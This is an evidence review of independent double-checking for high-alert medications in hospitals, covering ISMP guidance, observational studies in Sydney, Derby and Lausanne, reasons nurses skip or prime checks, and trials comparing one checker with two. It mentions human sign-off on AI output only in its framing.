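# Independent double-checking of high-alert medications in hospitals: what the evidence shows, and what it suggests about human sign-off on AI-generated work

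## What is an independent double-check, and why do hospitals require it?

An independent double-check is a procedure in which two qualified people, usually nurses, each complete every step of verifying a medicine before a patient receives it, without knowing what the other found. Hospitals in many countries require it for medicines that can do great harm in the wrong dose, such as insulin, opioids and heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The procedure rests on the assumption that a second person who starts afresh will probably catch a mistake the first one missed. Researchers and safety bodies disagree about how well that assumption holds on a working ward. Their disagreement also bears on human sign-off on AI-generated work, in which a person formally approves an AI system's output before anyone uses it.

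### High-alert medications

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit that works to prevent medication errors, publishes a list of medicines that call for special safeguards. The current edition, *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), defines a high-alert medication as a drug with a heightened risk of causing significant harm when used in error. Insulin, for example, is on the list because a mistake with it can seriously harm the patient. ISMP leaves open whether staff make more mistakes with these drugs than with others.

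The first list of high-alert medications, in 1989, had six drugs, and all six are still listed, according to ISMP (2024). The previous edition, from ISMP (2018), listed about twenty classes of medicine and a dozen single drugs, including insulin, opioids (by vein, by mouth or through the skin), anticoagulants, chemotherapy, drugs that paralyse muscles during surgery, and concentrated potassium chloride. It also included plain sterile water in containers of 100 mL or more, because water that runs straight into a vein bursts red blood cells. ISMP based that edition on error reports, published cases, a survey of practitioners and a review by its staff and advisers.

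The main addition in 2024 was tranexamic acid injection, which controls bleeding. Staff have confused its vials with similar-looking anaesthetic vials, which hospitals often keep in the same surgical areas. Tranexamic acid is highly toxic to nerves when injected near the spinal cord, and ISMP estimates that this mistake kills about 50% of patients.

Not every drug on the list has to be double-checked. ISMP also suggests standardizing how the drugs are ordered and stored, limiting access to them, and adding extra labels and automated alerts. In the 2018 edition, it cautioned that manual independent double-checks may not be practical for every drug listed. Each hospital or health authority writes its own rule. Health PEI, which runs public health care in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island, requires nurses to do independent double-checks for only some of its high-alert medications,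 and also uses infusion pumps with programmed dose limits as a safeguard.

### From the order to the patient

*Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms* describes how errors can occur in prescribing, preparing or giving a medicine. A medication administration error occurs when a nurse prepares or gives a dose in a way that departs from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

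The steps are easier to follow with a case. Suppose that a child who weighs 12 kg needs morphine, an opioid painkiller, and that the ward stocks it as a solution of 10 mg in each millilitre. (The case is invented, and its numbers are there for the arithmetic.)

- **The order.** The prescriber orders 0.1 mg of morphine per kilogram of body weight. She could pick the wrong drug, open the wrong child's chart or work from a bad weight. Twelve kilograms is about 26 pounds, so a colleague who typed 26 into a field meant for kilograms would have more than doubled the dose before any nurse saw the order.
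- **The calculation.** The nurse has two sums to do. The dose is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 mg. The volume that contains it is 1.2 ÷ 10 = 0.12 mL. A slip in either sum changes the dose, and a misplaced decimal point changes it tenfold.
- **Drawing up.** The nurse takes a vial from the cupboard and pulls the solution into a syringe. Here she can pick up a similar-looking vial, or the right drug at another concentration, or misread the markings on the syringe.
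- **The patient's identity.** A correct syringe can still go to the wrong child.
- **The pump rate.** A single injection ends at the bedside. If the morphine is to run in continuously, the nurse also has to set an infusion pump and connect the line to the right port.

Nurses learn a short form of all this as the "five rights": right patient, right drug, right dose, right route and right time.

Some health authorities require a separate check at each step. The *Provincial Clinical Standard for High Alert Medications* from Shared Health, Manitoba's provincial health organisation, requires a second person to independently check all calculations for these drugs, except in emergencies such as resuscitation. For infusions, the standard also calls for both people to check the pump settings and trace the tubing from the container through the pump to the patient. They do this when the infusion starts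 and whenever someone changes the rate, dose or container or hands the patient over to another team. There are exceptions, such as in adult intensive care, where nurses don't need a second check each time they adjust the rate of certain drugs on a prescriber's order.

### One slip under three kinds of check

If the first nurse misplaces the decimal point in the second calculation, she gets 1.2 mL instead of 0.12 mL and draws up 12 mg of morphine, ten times the order. Too much morphine slows a patient's breathing and can stop it.

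This slip is harder to see than most because the order comes to 1.2 milligrams and the syringe contains 1.2 millilitres. Anyone who compares the numbers but overlooks the units will see a match.

In a **single check**, one nurse verifies the medicine alone before giving it. Here, that is the nurse who made the slip. If she redoes the division from the start, she may well get 0.12 and notice the error. If she only checks that the syringe holds the 1.2 she had in mind, she will find that it does, and the child will get 12 mg. The tendency to see what one expects is called confirmation bias, and it is ISMP's main objection to having the same person prepare and check a medicine.

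A **double-check** is any procedure in which a second person also verifies the medicine. The first checker is usually the person who prepares the dose, and the second checker is a colleague who verifies it afterward. Double-checks are done in very different ways, and what the first checker says matters a great deal.

Suppose the nurse holds out the syringe and asks a colleague, "That's 1.2 mL, can you check it?" This is a **primed double-check**, in which one person tells the other something that could steer the check. The colleague sees that the plunger does stand at 1.2 mL, and she may also find a 1.2 in the chart. Her confirmation is accurate, but the mistake was in the division, which nobody has repeated. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* uses almost the same example, in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and announces five units of insulin.

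A second checker who has been told the answer can still do the calculation herself, and some will, but she does it with a figure already in mind. If her result differs by a decimal place, she has to decide which of them made the mistake. A drug name can prime her too. If the first checker says "Here's the morphine," the second checker expects to read "morphine" on the vial.

In an **independent double-check**, each person does every step without being told what the other found. For example, a nurse says only that she has a dose ready for the child in bed four and needs a check. A second nurse opens the chart and reads the order and the child's weight. She calculates a dose of 1.2 mg, reads the concentration off the vial, and works out that the volume should be 0.12 mL. Only then does she look at the syringe, which holds ten times that amount, so the two nurses stop and repeat every step.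 The overdose would have reached the child only if the second nurse had made the same tenfold error or failed to notice the difference.

The sequence matters because the filled syringe shows the first checker's result. A second checker who looks at it before doing her own calculation learns that result even if nobody tells her. The syringe can also help her notice an error. A volume of 0.12 mL calls for a 1 mL syringe, but 1.2 mL won't fit in one, so a nurse who drew up 1.2 mL by mistake must have used a larger one. ISMP suggests that both people ask, among other questions, whether the syringe is the right type.

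### What counts as independent

Published definitions agree that a second person must check without prior knowledge. *High Alert Medication* (2022), a policy from Women's College Hospital in Toronto, calls for a second practitioner to verify in this way. For a dose, Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) specify in *Double checking the administration of medicines* that the second person follows a series of steps and reaches a calculation without knowing any previous one.

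Definitions differ more on how much the two people should check. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, a randomised simulation trial from March 2026, each nurse separately checks the five rights. ISMP's checklist covers whether the drug, dose and route match the order, but also whether the drug suits the patient's diagnosis, whether the dose suits the patient's weight and laboratory results, and whether the patient has an allergy. The difference would matter for the child whose weight someone entered as 26 kg. Two nurses who only compared the syringe with the order would both accept 2.6 mg, but a nurse who also considered whether the dose suited such a small child might question it.

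Other official wording leaves out independence. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013), a briefing from the University of New South Wales, found no universal definition of double-checking and contrasted two texts from the Australian state of New South Wales. An advisory group on medicines defined the procedure as two people separately checking each component of the work, for example by each calculating a dose and then comparing results. The state health department's directive on intravenous medicines listed what a second person should check (drug, dose, calculation, fluid and patient identity), but the passage quoted in the briefing does not mention checking separately, so a primed double-check would satisfy it.

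A second signature alone is a weaker safeguard than a double-check. Many hospitals have both people sign to record the double-check, and ISMP warns that some staff treat signing as the whole task.

### The case for independence

ISMP argues that two people are unlikely to make the same mistake if they work separately, but can do so if they work together or if one tells the other what result to expect. It gives chemotherapy as a model. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then goes back to the order, recalculates the dose and compares her own result with what the pharmacy sent.

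The argument holds better for some errors than for others, and ISMP classifies them by origin. An endogenous error arises within one person, from a random lapse such as a miscalculation or the misplaced decimal point. A colleague who does the sum afresh will rarely repeat it. An exogenous error comes from the surroundings, such as a confusing label, poor packaging or unclear presentation of information. The second checker sees the same label and packaging, so she can make the same mistake even if nobody has told her the first checker's result. The tranexamic acid mix-ups are of this kind. Two nurses can each pick up a vial, see the anaesthetic they expect, and both be wrong despite checking independently.

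For that reason, ISMP does not want hospitals to rely on the double-check alone, and it recommends it for only a few high-risk tasks and medicines. It considers a bedside barcode scan more reliable than a second nurse for catching a wrong drug or a wrong patient. A second nurse is more useful, in its view, for catching a wrongly programmed pump or a mixed-up infusion line.

### Where the practice came from

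The idea came from engineering. Johanna Westbrook, a patient-safety researcher in Sydney and a critic of mandatory double-checking, traces early accounts of the practice to the United States in the 1960s. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (May 2026), she describes it as applying the engineering principle of redundancy to reduce medication administration errors. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) also traces the practice to engineering, but credits resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working safely under strain. That field took its name only in the 2000s, so if Westbrook's date is right, the practice must owe more to redundancy.

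Redundancy means duplicating a part that must not fail. If a plant needs one cooling pump, the engineer installs two, and cooling stops only when both fail. If the pumps fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances of failing, which is far smaller than either. Hospitals add a second nurse for the same reason. But the first nurse can tell the second what she ought to find, and the requirement of independence is meant to prevent that.

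Alsulami and colleagues also point to precedents in aviation, where checklists and double-checks became mandatory, and in blood transfusion and radiotherapy, which adopted similar procedures. By 2012 the double-check was standard in many British children's hospitals, where nearly every dose requires a calculation like the one above because it depends on the patient's weight.

In many hospital pharmacies, staff who have made up a medicine put it in a separate area, where a colleague checks it later. The checker can still see from the label what the first person believed the medicine to be, but she can compare it with the prescription at her own pace, without that person there to announce the answer or hurry her. On a ward, the nurse who wants the check is usually beside the checker, holding the syringe.

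## Told to check independently, what do nurses do?

They mostly do a primed double-check. The fullest evidence comes from a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers followed nurses on medicine rounds in 2016 and recorded how they checked each dose. Nurses brought in a second person for 93.5% of the 3,563 doses that required one, but only 36 of the 3,563 (1.0%) had an independent double-check (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*).

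### The Sydney wards

The hospital's rule covered every medicine except those on a short list. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the medicine and any fluid used to dilute it, the calculation, the prepared dose and the child's identity. The nurses were not to share details of the medicine with each other before or during the check, and a flow chart showed who did what. The rule was specific, though Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that some nurses may not have read it or fully understood it. It also required the second nurse to check in the presence of the first, which probably worked against the other provisions.

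Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications trained for eight weeks, then spent 22 weeks shadowing 298 nurses on nine medical and surgical wards, on weekdays and weekends between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. They saw the nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded the drug, strength, dose, route and type of check on a handheld device, but they could not see the patients' charts. A reviewer later compared each entry with the chart to find errors. The reviewer did not know how the nurses had checked each dose, which matters because knowing that two nurses had checked it might have made the reviewer more lenient.

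A check counted as independent only if both nurses did every step the observer could see and neither steered the other. The steps were comparing the medicine with the chart, checking the amount in the syringe and checking the finished dose. The researchers left out the check of the child's identity. The whole check counted as primed if one nurse gave the other a hint at any step, and as incomplete if either nurse missed a step.

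| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without a full one | 71 | 37 |

The primed category includes both nurses who only named the drug and nurses who read out the drug, the sum and the answer. Westbrook and colleagues could not tell whether the amount of priming made a difference, so the 92.5% does not show how often the second nurse simply agreed. But the nurses knew that someone was watching them. If that changed their behaviour at all, it probably made them follow the policy more closely, so the share of independent checks on an ordinary day may have been lower than 1%.

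### Errors with and without a double-check

The error counts in the table include even minor medication administration errors, but not doses given at the wrong time. Where the policy required a double-check, doses that got one had almost the same error rate as doses that did not. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, and found an odds ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This means the estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, includes 1, meaning no difference.

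The interval also includes a sizeable benefit. Suppose that 71 of every 100 doses contain an error when they don't get a full double-check. An odds ratio of 0.89 would reduce that to about 69. The low end of the interval, 0.65, would reduce it to about 61, and the high end, 1.21, would raise it to about 75. The data are therefore consistent with double-checking preventing an error in ten of every hundred doses, and also with it doing slight harm. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that mandatory double-checking, as nurses performed it, brought no additional safety benefit, which is a firmer conclusion than the interval supports.

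The interval is wide because nurses usually did the required double-check. Only 231 of the doses that required one went without a full check, which leaves few to compare with the other 3,332. Some of the 231 had a partial check, since the researchers counted incomplete checks as no check. The whole study had 104 incomplete checks, so up to nearly half of the comparison group could have had some help from a second nurse. That would make the two groups look more alike than if the comparison group had had no checks at all.

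Two other features of the study could hide a benefit. Nurses may have skipped the check for doses they thought were safe, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The error count also includes mistakes that a second nurse has little chance of catching, such as the first nurse giving an injection too fast after the check.

Westbrook and colleagues had so few independent double-checks that they pooled them with the primed ones, with independent checks making up about 1% of the pool. Their result therefore effectively compares primed double-checks with checks by a single nurse, and it doesn't show whether independent checks prevent errors. Answering that takes an experiment, such as the randomised simulation trial of March 2026.

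### When nurses chose to check

The hospital let nurses decide whether to double-check some medicines, such as creams, vitamins, oral antibiotics and inhaled drugs. Nurses asked for a double-check on 416 of those 1,577 doses, and errors were less common when they did (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). The errors also tended to be less serious (odds ratio 0.75, 0.57 to 0.99). Wrong doses account for the difference, at 17.3 per 100 double-checked doses against 29.0 per 100 for the rest.

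Double-checks may work when nurses ask for them because they have a reason to. Westbrook and colleagues lean towards this interpretation and suggest giving clinical judgement a larger role. They found that nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits the idea that nurses ask when they are uncertain.

But nurses were also more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, when they used paper charts and after 6 p.m. A nurse who has time to fetch a colleague to check a tube of cream probably has time to read the order carefully too. The statistical model adjusted for multitasking, chart type and hour, but not for how rushed or careful the nurse was at the time. The bias could also run the other way, because nurses may ask mainly about doses that worry them. Those doses would be more error-prone, and the true benefit would be larger than 0.71 suggests.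 Only a study that assigned checks at random could settle the question.

Of those 416 checks, 409 were primed. If the benefit is real, it came from the kind of check the policy was written to prevent, which is hard to reconcile with the view that priming makes a second check worthless.

### What the checks cost

The observers timed 803 double-checks, which took an average of 6.4 minutes each of the second nurse's time. Checks of intravenous medicines averaged 7.9 minutes, and other checks averaged 5.5. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required a double-check for 69% of them. At the average time per check, that is about 133 nurse-hours a day, or roughly seventeen eight-hour shifts. Westbrook and colleagues put the cost at about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

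They offer these figures as broad indicators, and the true figures are probably higher. The timing started when the second nurse arrived, so it left out the search for her and the first nurse's own time. The two nurses also spent six minutes together with the same syringe and chart, which is a long time to avoid talking about the medicine.

### Which steps nurses leave out

*Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) reports on a 78-bed children's hospital in Derby, England, that required a double-check for every medicine. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children* (Alsulami, 2013), gives a fuller account. Alsulami accompanied nurses on their rounds from April to July 2012 and watched them give 2,000 doses to 876 patients. For each dose, he recorded whether both nurses took part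 in each of 11 steps, with four more steps for medicines given into a vein.

Both nurses took part at least 90% of the time in 11 of the 15 steps. The table shows the other four steps, and three of the 11 for comparison.

| Step | All doses | Weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each nurse calculates the dose separately | 30% | 25% | 48% |
| Syringes of flushing fluid carry a label | 67% | 68% | 67% |
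| Both check the speed of an injection into a vein | 71% | 66% | 77% |
| Both are present when the patient gets the medicine | 83% | 87% | 68% |
| Both check the patient's identity | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Both check the measured dose | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Both sign the record | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The hospital's procedure explicitly asked the two nurses to work separately on only one step, calculation, and they did that step least often. They could comply with most of the other steps by looking at the same thing at the same time.

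This is also why the 30% in Derby and the 1% in Sydney do not contradict each other. If two nurses did separate sums after one of them had named the drug, the dose would count towards the 30% in Derby but would be classed as primed in Sydney. A summary of Alsulami and colleagues' paper on PSNet, the American government's patient-safety website, applies the 30% to whole drug administrations, but the figure covers only the calculation.

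The figure may be somewhat low, because an observer can miss a calculation that a nurse does in her head. Alsulami writes only that separate calculation was often not obvious to him. He was the only observer, in one hospital, so his coding could not be checked against anyone else's. He also found no dosing errors in the 2,000 doses, so the study cannot show that the missing calculations let any errors through.

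Alsulami suggests that nurses did better at weekends because doctors and other staff interrupted them less. Nurses in the Sydney study were also more likely to complete a required double-check at a weekend (odds ratio 1.50). In Derby, separate calculation nearly doubled at weekends, but the share of doses with both nurses at the bedside fell from 87% to 68%. Fewer interruptions would not explain that fall, though lower staffing might. The thesis has no staffing figures by day to test this.

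### Two people in the same room

*Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) reports on a training exercise at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. The researchers set up a room in the geriatric department with a mannequin, a mock electronic record and a medicine cabinet, and hid errors in it. Between 2022 and 2024, 86 pairs of staff prepared morphine and gave it to the fictitious patient. The department required an independent double-check for opioids, and under its guidelines the second person was supposed to repeat the whole preparation from the start.

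Two assessors scored each pair's double-check on seven items: the five rights, going back to the original prescription and drug container, and speaking clearly and aloud. The median pair did one of the seven. Of the five rights, 48% of pairs checked the dose, 30% the drug, 24% the patient's identity, 12% the time and 9% the route. The prescription and container were consulted by 29%. Doctors made up 24 of the 86 pairs and had a median of zero, but the median for the pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants was still only one.

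In the scenario, the order was for 3 mg of oral morphine, or 0.3 mL of a 10 mg/mL solution. The cabinet did not contain that solution, but it had an oral solution of 1 mg/mL and an injectable one of 10 mg/mL. If a nurse drew up 0.3 mL from the oral bottle, the patient would get 0.3 mg, a tenth of the order, and a colleague who checked only the volume would miss the error. Hannou and colleagues warn that staff often assume that checking the volume confirms the dose. Only 55% of pairs noticed that they had the wrong strength or form.

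The exercise can't show how well a fresh second checker would have done, because both partners worked through the whole task together. Hannou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but add that working together resembles ordinary practice. They propose that in future one person should prepare the dose alone and the other should come in afterwards. Their scoring also gave pairs credit for speaking each step aloud, which helps the partners follow each other but can tell the second person what the first has found.

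### Why the second check gives way

To find out why nurses skip required double-checks, Zhao, Liu and colleagues reviewed 14 studies published up to November 2024 (*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, 2026). Ten examined the reasons, and the other four tested ways to raise adherence.

The most obvious reason is that no colleague is available. Of the 48 Derby nurses who answered Alsulami's questionnaire after his observations, 31 named the lack of an available colleague as an obstacle, 40 named staff shortages and workload, and 41 named interruptions. In accounts included by Zhao and colleagues, nurses in a New Zealand children's hospital described crowded medicine rooms where people kept interrupting them. Some junior nurses there were reluctant to approach a senior colleague for fear of annoying her or seeming to question her expertise. Distance also matters. Newly qualified nurses in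 an Australian hospital had a colleague check the preparation of certain medicines 97% of the time, but had one check at the bedside only 80% of the time. Colleagues were already in the medicine room, while checking at the bedside took an extra trip.

Other nurses could have found a colleague but saw no need. In *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration* (2024), the Dutch researchers van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues compared the official procedure with how 77 nurses on ten wards described their own work. They found four variations on the prescribed double-check. Time pressure was the most important reason for skipping it. Nurses short of time decided whether to interrupt a colleague by considering how stable the patient was and how hard the calculation was. Trust in their own skill, or a colleague's, also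 affected the decision. The review by Zhao and colleagues adds that nurses were less likely to ask for a check when they knew the medicine well, and more likely when the calculation was difficult or the infusion complicated.

Checking selectively is a sensible way to ration scarce time, and van Stralen and colleagues note that most high-risk doses cause no incident even though adherence is low. The weakness is that nurses rely on their own confidence to decide when to ask for a check. In the invented case, the nurse who calculates 1.2 mL of morphine instead of 0.12 mL thinks she has done an easy sum correctly, so she won't ask for a second check if she does so only when a calculation feels difficult.

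Most of these reasons explain why a nurse skips the check, but not why she primes the colleague doing it. The Sydney nurses rarely skipped the check, but they gave the colleague information that could influence it. The same pressures seem likely to apply, since saying "morphine, 1.2 mL" is quicker than waiting while a colleague finds the order and does the calculation, but the reviewed studies offer little direct evidence on this.

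Some nurses also seem not to know that the two checks are meant to be independent. In New Zealand, practice varied partly because staff were unsure what "independent" meant. In Derby, 40 of the 48 nurses who answered Alsulami's questionnaire said they knew exactly what the hospital's procedure involved. Thirty-five described it, but only one gave a complete description, which included checking the dose separately. Others wrote things like "medication checked by 2 trained staff". More than half of the 48 had never been trained in the procedure.

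The questionnaire also casts doubt on what nurses report about their own checking. When Alsulami asked which parts of the check they paid least attention to, those who answered named none, although he had watched the same staff leave out the separate calculation for about 70% of doses. Of 48 nurses, 45 saw no difference between weekdays and weekends, although he had measured a large one. Only 40% of the nurses who received the form returned it, so the answers may not represent the whole staff. The doubt still matters because six of the ten studies on reasons in the 2026 review are qualitative and rest largely on what nurses told interviewers. Those studies are a better guide to what nurses find difficult than to how often they check.

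### Attempts to raise adherence

The four programmes in the review by Zhao and colleagues had very different results. The most convincing one was in the radiology rooms of an American children's hospital, where staff sedate children for scans using infusion pumps. Subramanyam and colleagues wanted a second person to verify the pump settings each time. Between August 2014 and February 2015, they ran 24 short cycles of testing and adjustment, with training, reminders and weekly progress charts. They also changed the electronic record and added the check to the team's existing pause before a procedure. Two-person verification rose from 0% to 90% of cases and stayed there. The checks caught four programming errors before any drug reached a child, and in more than 90% of cases they did not delay the start.

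Attaching the check to the pause probably mattered a good deal, because it solves the problem nurses complain about most. The team is already in the room and has stopped work, while a ward nurse halfway through her medicine round has no such pause.

At two American rehabilitation units, staff giving insulin began asking the checking nurse to sign a sticker, which they put on the patient's diabetes chart. The units also used posters and training. In about four weeks, the share of insulin doses with a documented double-check rose from 35% (65 of 187) to 72% (167 of 230). A 3,200-bed hospital in China required two professionals to check high-alert medications independently before giving them, and backed this with barcode scanning and audits. It reported 100% adherence from January 2013 onward, based on inspections and a review of nursing records.

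In the Malaysian study, by contrast, checking declined. Researchers covertly watched nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit for two weeks, then gave them lectures, feedback, posters and a standard procedure, and covertly watched them again a year after the first round. Several steps in giving medicines improved, but the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79.3% to 4.7%. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of finding a second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues.

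Four programmes are too few to rank the methods, and they differ in almost everything, including how each hospital arrived at its number. The insulin units counted stickers, and the Chinese hospital used records and inspections that staff presumably knew about. In Malaysia, the nurses did not know that anyone was watching. Training also looks weaker than its popularity suggests, because the Malaysian nurses got plenty of it but had nobody to do the check with. In the review's account, none of the four hospitals counted how many of the checks were independent, so a hospital could copy the best of them and reach 90% with checks no more independent than Sydney's.

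### Two signatures

Hospitals mostly judge whether staff follow the rule from the record, where they take a second nurse's signature as evidence that she checked. In the Derby observations, Alsulami noted both what nurses did and what they signed. Both nurses signed for 1,987 of the 2,000 doses, but he saw them calculate separately for only 591. He therefore saw no separate calculation for at least 1,396 of the doses with two signatures, or 70%.

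Part of that gap might be due to nurses doing the arithmetic in their heads, but that can't explain a second gap. The hospital's procedure required both nurses to be at the bedside when the patient got the medicine, and to sign afterwards. Both were there for 1,667 doses, so at least 320 records had two signatures for a dose that at least one of the nurses did not see the patient take.

Records can overstate double-checking without anyone lying, because a nurse signs to show that she took part, and in her own view she did. *Double checking injectable medication administration* (Schutijser, Jongerden and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 27 nurses on four wards in two Dutch hospitals. To save time, the nurses had split the double-check of injectable medicines into a digital part and a physical part. They did the digital part routinely, but whether they did the physical part depended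 on staffing, how well they knew the medicine, its side effects and the patient's condition. If the digital part produces the entry in the record, an auditor who reads the record will find a high rate of double-checking but be unable to tell which doses a second nurse looked at.

In Sydney, signing for a check took longer with electronic records than on paper because both nurses had to log on to a computer. The odds that a required double-check took place were 28% lower with the electronic system than with paper charts, and Westbrook and colleagues suggest that the extra time may be the reason.

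Even a perfectly kept record of signatures would not show whether checks were independent, because independence depends on what the second nurse knew before she formed her own view. Her signature looks the same whether she worked out the dose from the order or glanced at a syringe that a colleague held up. Zhao and colleagues recommend a more informative record, in which each nurse enters her own calculation and the system flags any difference. That would at least show that the second nurse had produced a number, but not whether her colleague had told her the answer first. On a ward where they stand side by side, only someone watching would know that.

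## Do two nurses catch more errors than one?

Two nurses probably catch more errors than one, but nobody has reliably measured how many more. Most comparisons published up to 2024 lean towards fewer errors with a second nurse. But many have very small numbers or use methods that miss most errors, and few describe what the second nurse did.

### Why two reviews called the evidence insufficient

Two systematic reviews have examined double-checking. Alsulami and colleagues (2012) covered work up to October 2010 and included 16 articles. Only three were quantitative studies of errors, and most of the others asked staff what they thought of double-checking. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues extended the search to October 2018 in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). They looked for figures on errors, patient harm or adherence and found 13 studies. Seven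 compared errors with and without a double-check, and the other six reported only adherence. None measured harm. Adherence to double-checking ranged from 52% to 97% of doses.

Koyama and colleagues rated five of the 13 studies as poor, five as fair and three as good. They rated a study as good only if observers watched both the checks and the errors. One of the three good studies, Alsulami's in Derby, reported only adherence to double-checking. That left two good comparisons, a Finnish ward study and an American simulation.

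Both teams concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checking has no effect. Showing no effect would take a study large enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit, and none was close to that size. Jarman and colleagues (2002), for example, compared seven months of double-checking with seven months of single checks at a 400-bed Australian hospital, and staff reported nine errors in all. With so few errors, the true error rate under either policy could easily be twice the rate under the other. Koyama and colleagues report five errors in the single-checking months and four in the double-checking months, while Alsulami and colleagues and Ramasamy and colleagues report the reverse.

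Alsulami and colleagues wrote that the evidence neither supports nor refutes double-checking. Koyama and colleagues were similarly cautious in their abstract, but their conclusions also mention "an absence of effectiveness in reducing medication error rates and patient harm". The studies cannot support the claim about harm because none of them measured harm.

Even a large study that found no difference would be hard to interpret, because the result could mean either that a second check does not help or that the nurses did not do the check the policy described. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed double-checks. High adherence to double-checking does not mean that the checks were independent, as the primed checks in Sydney showed. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, by the researchers who ran the simulation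 trial of March 2026, still stated that there was no empirical evidence that independent double-checks detect errors better than a single nurse does.

Harm is harder to study than errors because it is much rarer. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4% of medication administration errors harm the patient. If 20% of doses contain an error, 2% of those errors do harm, and a double-check halves the number of errors, harmful doses would fall from 4 in every 1,000 to 2. A trial would need about 12,000 doses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and more to account for each nurse giving many doses. The Sydney observers needed 22 weeks to watch 5,140 doses. Koyama and colleagues infer that even a large drop in errors might not reduce harm much, but they add that the value of a double-check may lie in preventing rare catastrophes, which studies of this size would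 probably miss. A later study of 37,968 high-risk doses in an American paediatric intensive care unit found that double-checks improved neither deaths nor length of stay, according to the website Patient Safety Solutions.

### Counting errors on wards

The largest trial in either review took place in three wards of a geriatric assessment and rehabilitation unit in New South Wales. Kruse and colleagues (1992) randomly assigned one ward to use two nurses for 23 weeks and then one nurse for 23 weeks, another to do the reverse, and a third to keep two nurses throughout. This crossover design let them compare each switching ward with itself.

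Nurses gave 129,234 doses in the 46 weeks, and chart audits and incident reports found 319 errors. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 3.51) and 2.12 with two (1.69 to 2.55). That is a 29% reduction, or 0.86 fewer errors per 1,000 doses.

Kruse and colleagues nevertheless advised against using two nurses. Ramasamy and colleagues explain that more than 95% of the errors were minor, and that a week-long time study showed single-checking would save 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. Dividing those hours by the number of errors prevented per 1,000 doses gives about 20 hours of nursing time for each recorded error prevented. If the errors that the second nurse prevented were as mild as the rest, preventing one that was worse than minor took some 400 hours or more.

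These estimates of nursing time per prevented error depend heavily on how many errors the auditors recorded. Koyama and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 25% of doses contained an error, while Kruse and colleagues found errors in about 0.3%. Auditors can see from a chart that nobody signed for a dose, but they usually can't see that a nurse measured 5 mL instead of 2.5 mL. If the true rate on these wards was 200 errors per 1,000 doses and the second nurse prevented 29% of them, each prevented error would have taken about 18 minutes of nursing time instead of 20 hours. Nobody knows whether the 29% applies to errors the auditors couldn't see, so the trial doesn't settle whether double-checking is worth the nursing time.

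The trial has other weaknesses. Error rates fell in all three wards as it went on, perhaps because staff knew that researchers were counting errors. The analysis did not account for the same nurses giving many of the doses, an omission that usually makes a confidence interval too narrow. The trial also covered only medicines that patients swallowed, inhaled or put on their skin, and left out restricted drugs, so it provides little evidence about injected insulin or heparin infusions.

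The time needed would also differ for such medicines. Seventeen hours per 1,000 doses is about one minute per dose, while the checks that Westbrook and colleagues timed in Sydney took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Checking a tablet for an adult takes less work than checking a dose that depends on a child's weight.

Modic and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned five units of a 1,400-bed American hospital either to double-check injections of insulin, a high-alert medication, or to follow the usual policy, which did not require double-checking. Nurses gave 5,238 injections to 266 patients with diabetes. After the researchers allowed for which nurse gave each injection, the odds ratio was 0.85 in favour of double-checking, but the interval (0.59 to 1.21) included no difference. Before that adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.64 to 0.81), and the interval excluded no difference.

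Adjusting for repeated injections by the same nurse matters because a careful nurse may give a hundred correct injections under any policy. Without that adjustment, each injection counts as separate evidence for the policy on her unit.

The trial also measured errors differently in the two groups, which no adjustment could fix. Nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in the records. People usually report fewer errors than auditors find, so the double-checking group would probably have looked better even if the second nurse had made no difference. This alone could explain the modest advantage that remains after the adjustment.

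The Finnish study found the largest benefit of any ward study in the 2020 review. Härkänen and colleagues (2015) had observers watch 32 nurses give 1,058 doses to 122 patients on four wards of an adult hospital, then compared the observers' notes with the electronic records. The nurses double-checked 856 doses (81%), and the odds of an error were much lower for those doses (odds ratio 0.44, 0.27 to 0.72). If 25 of every 100 single-checked doses contained an error, about 13 of every 100 double-checked doses would.

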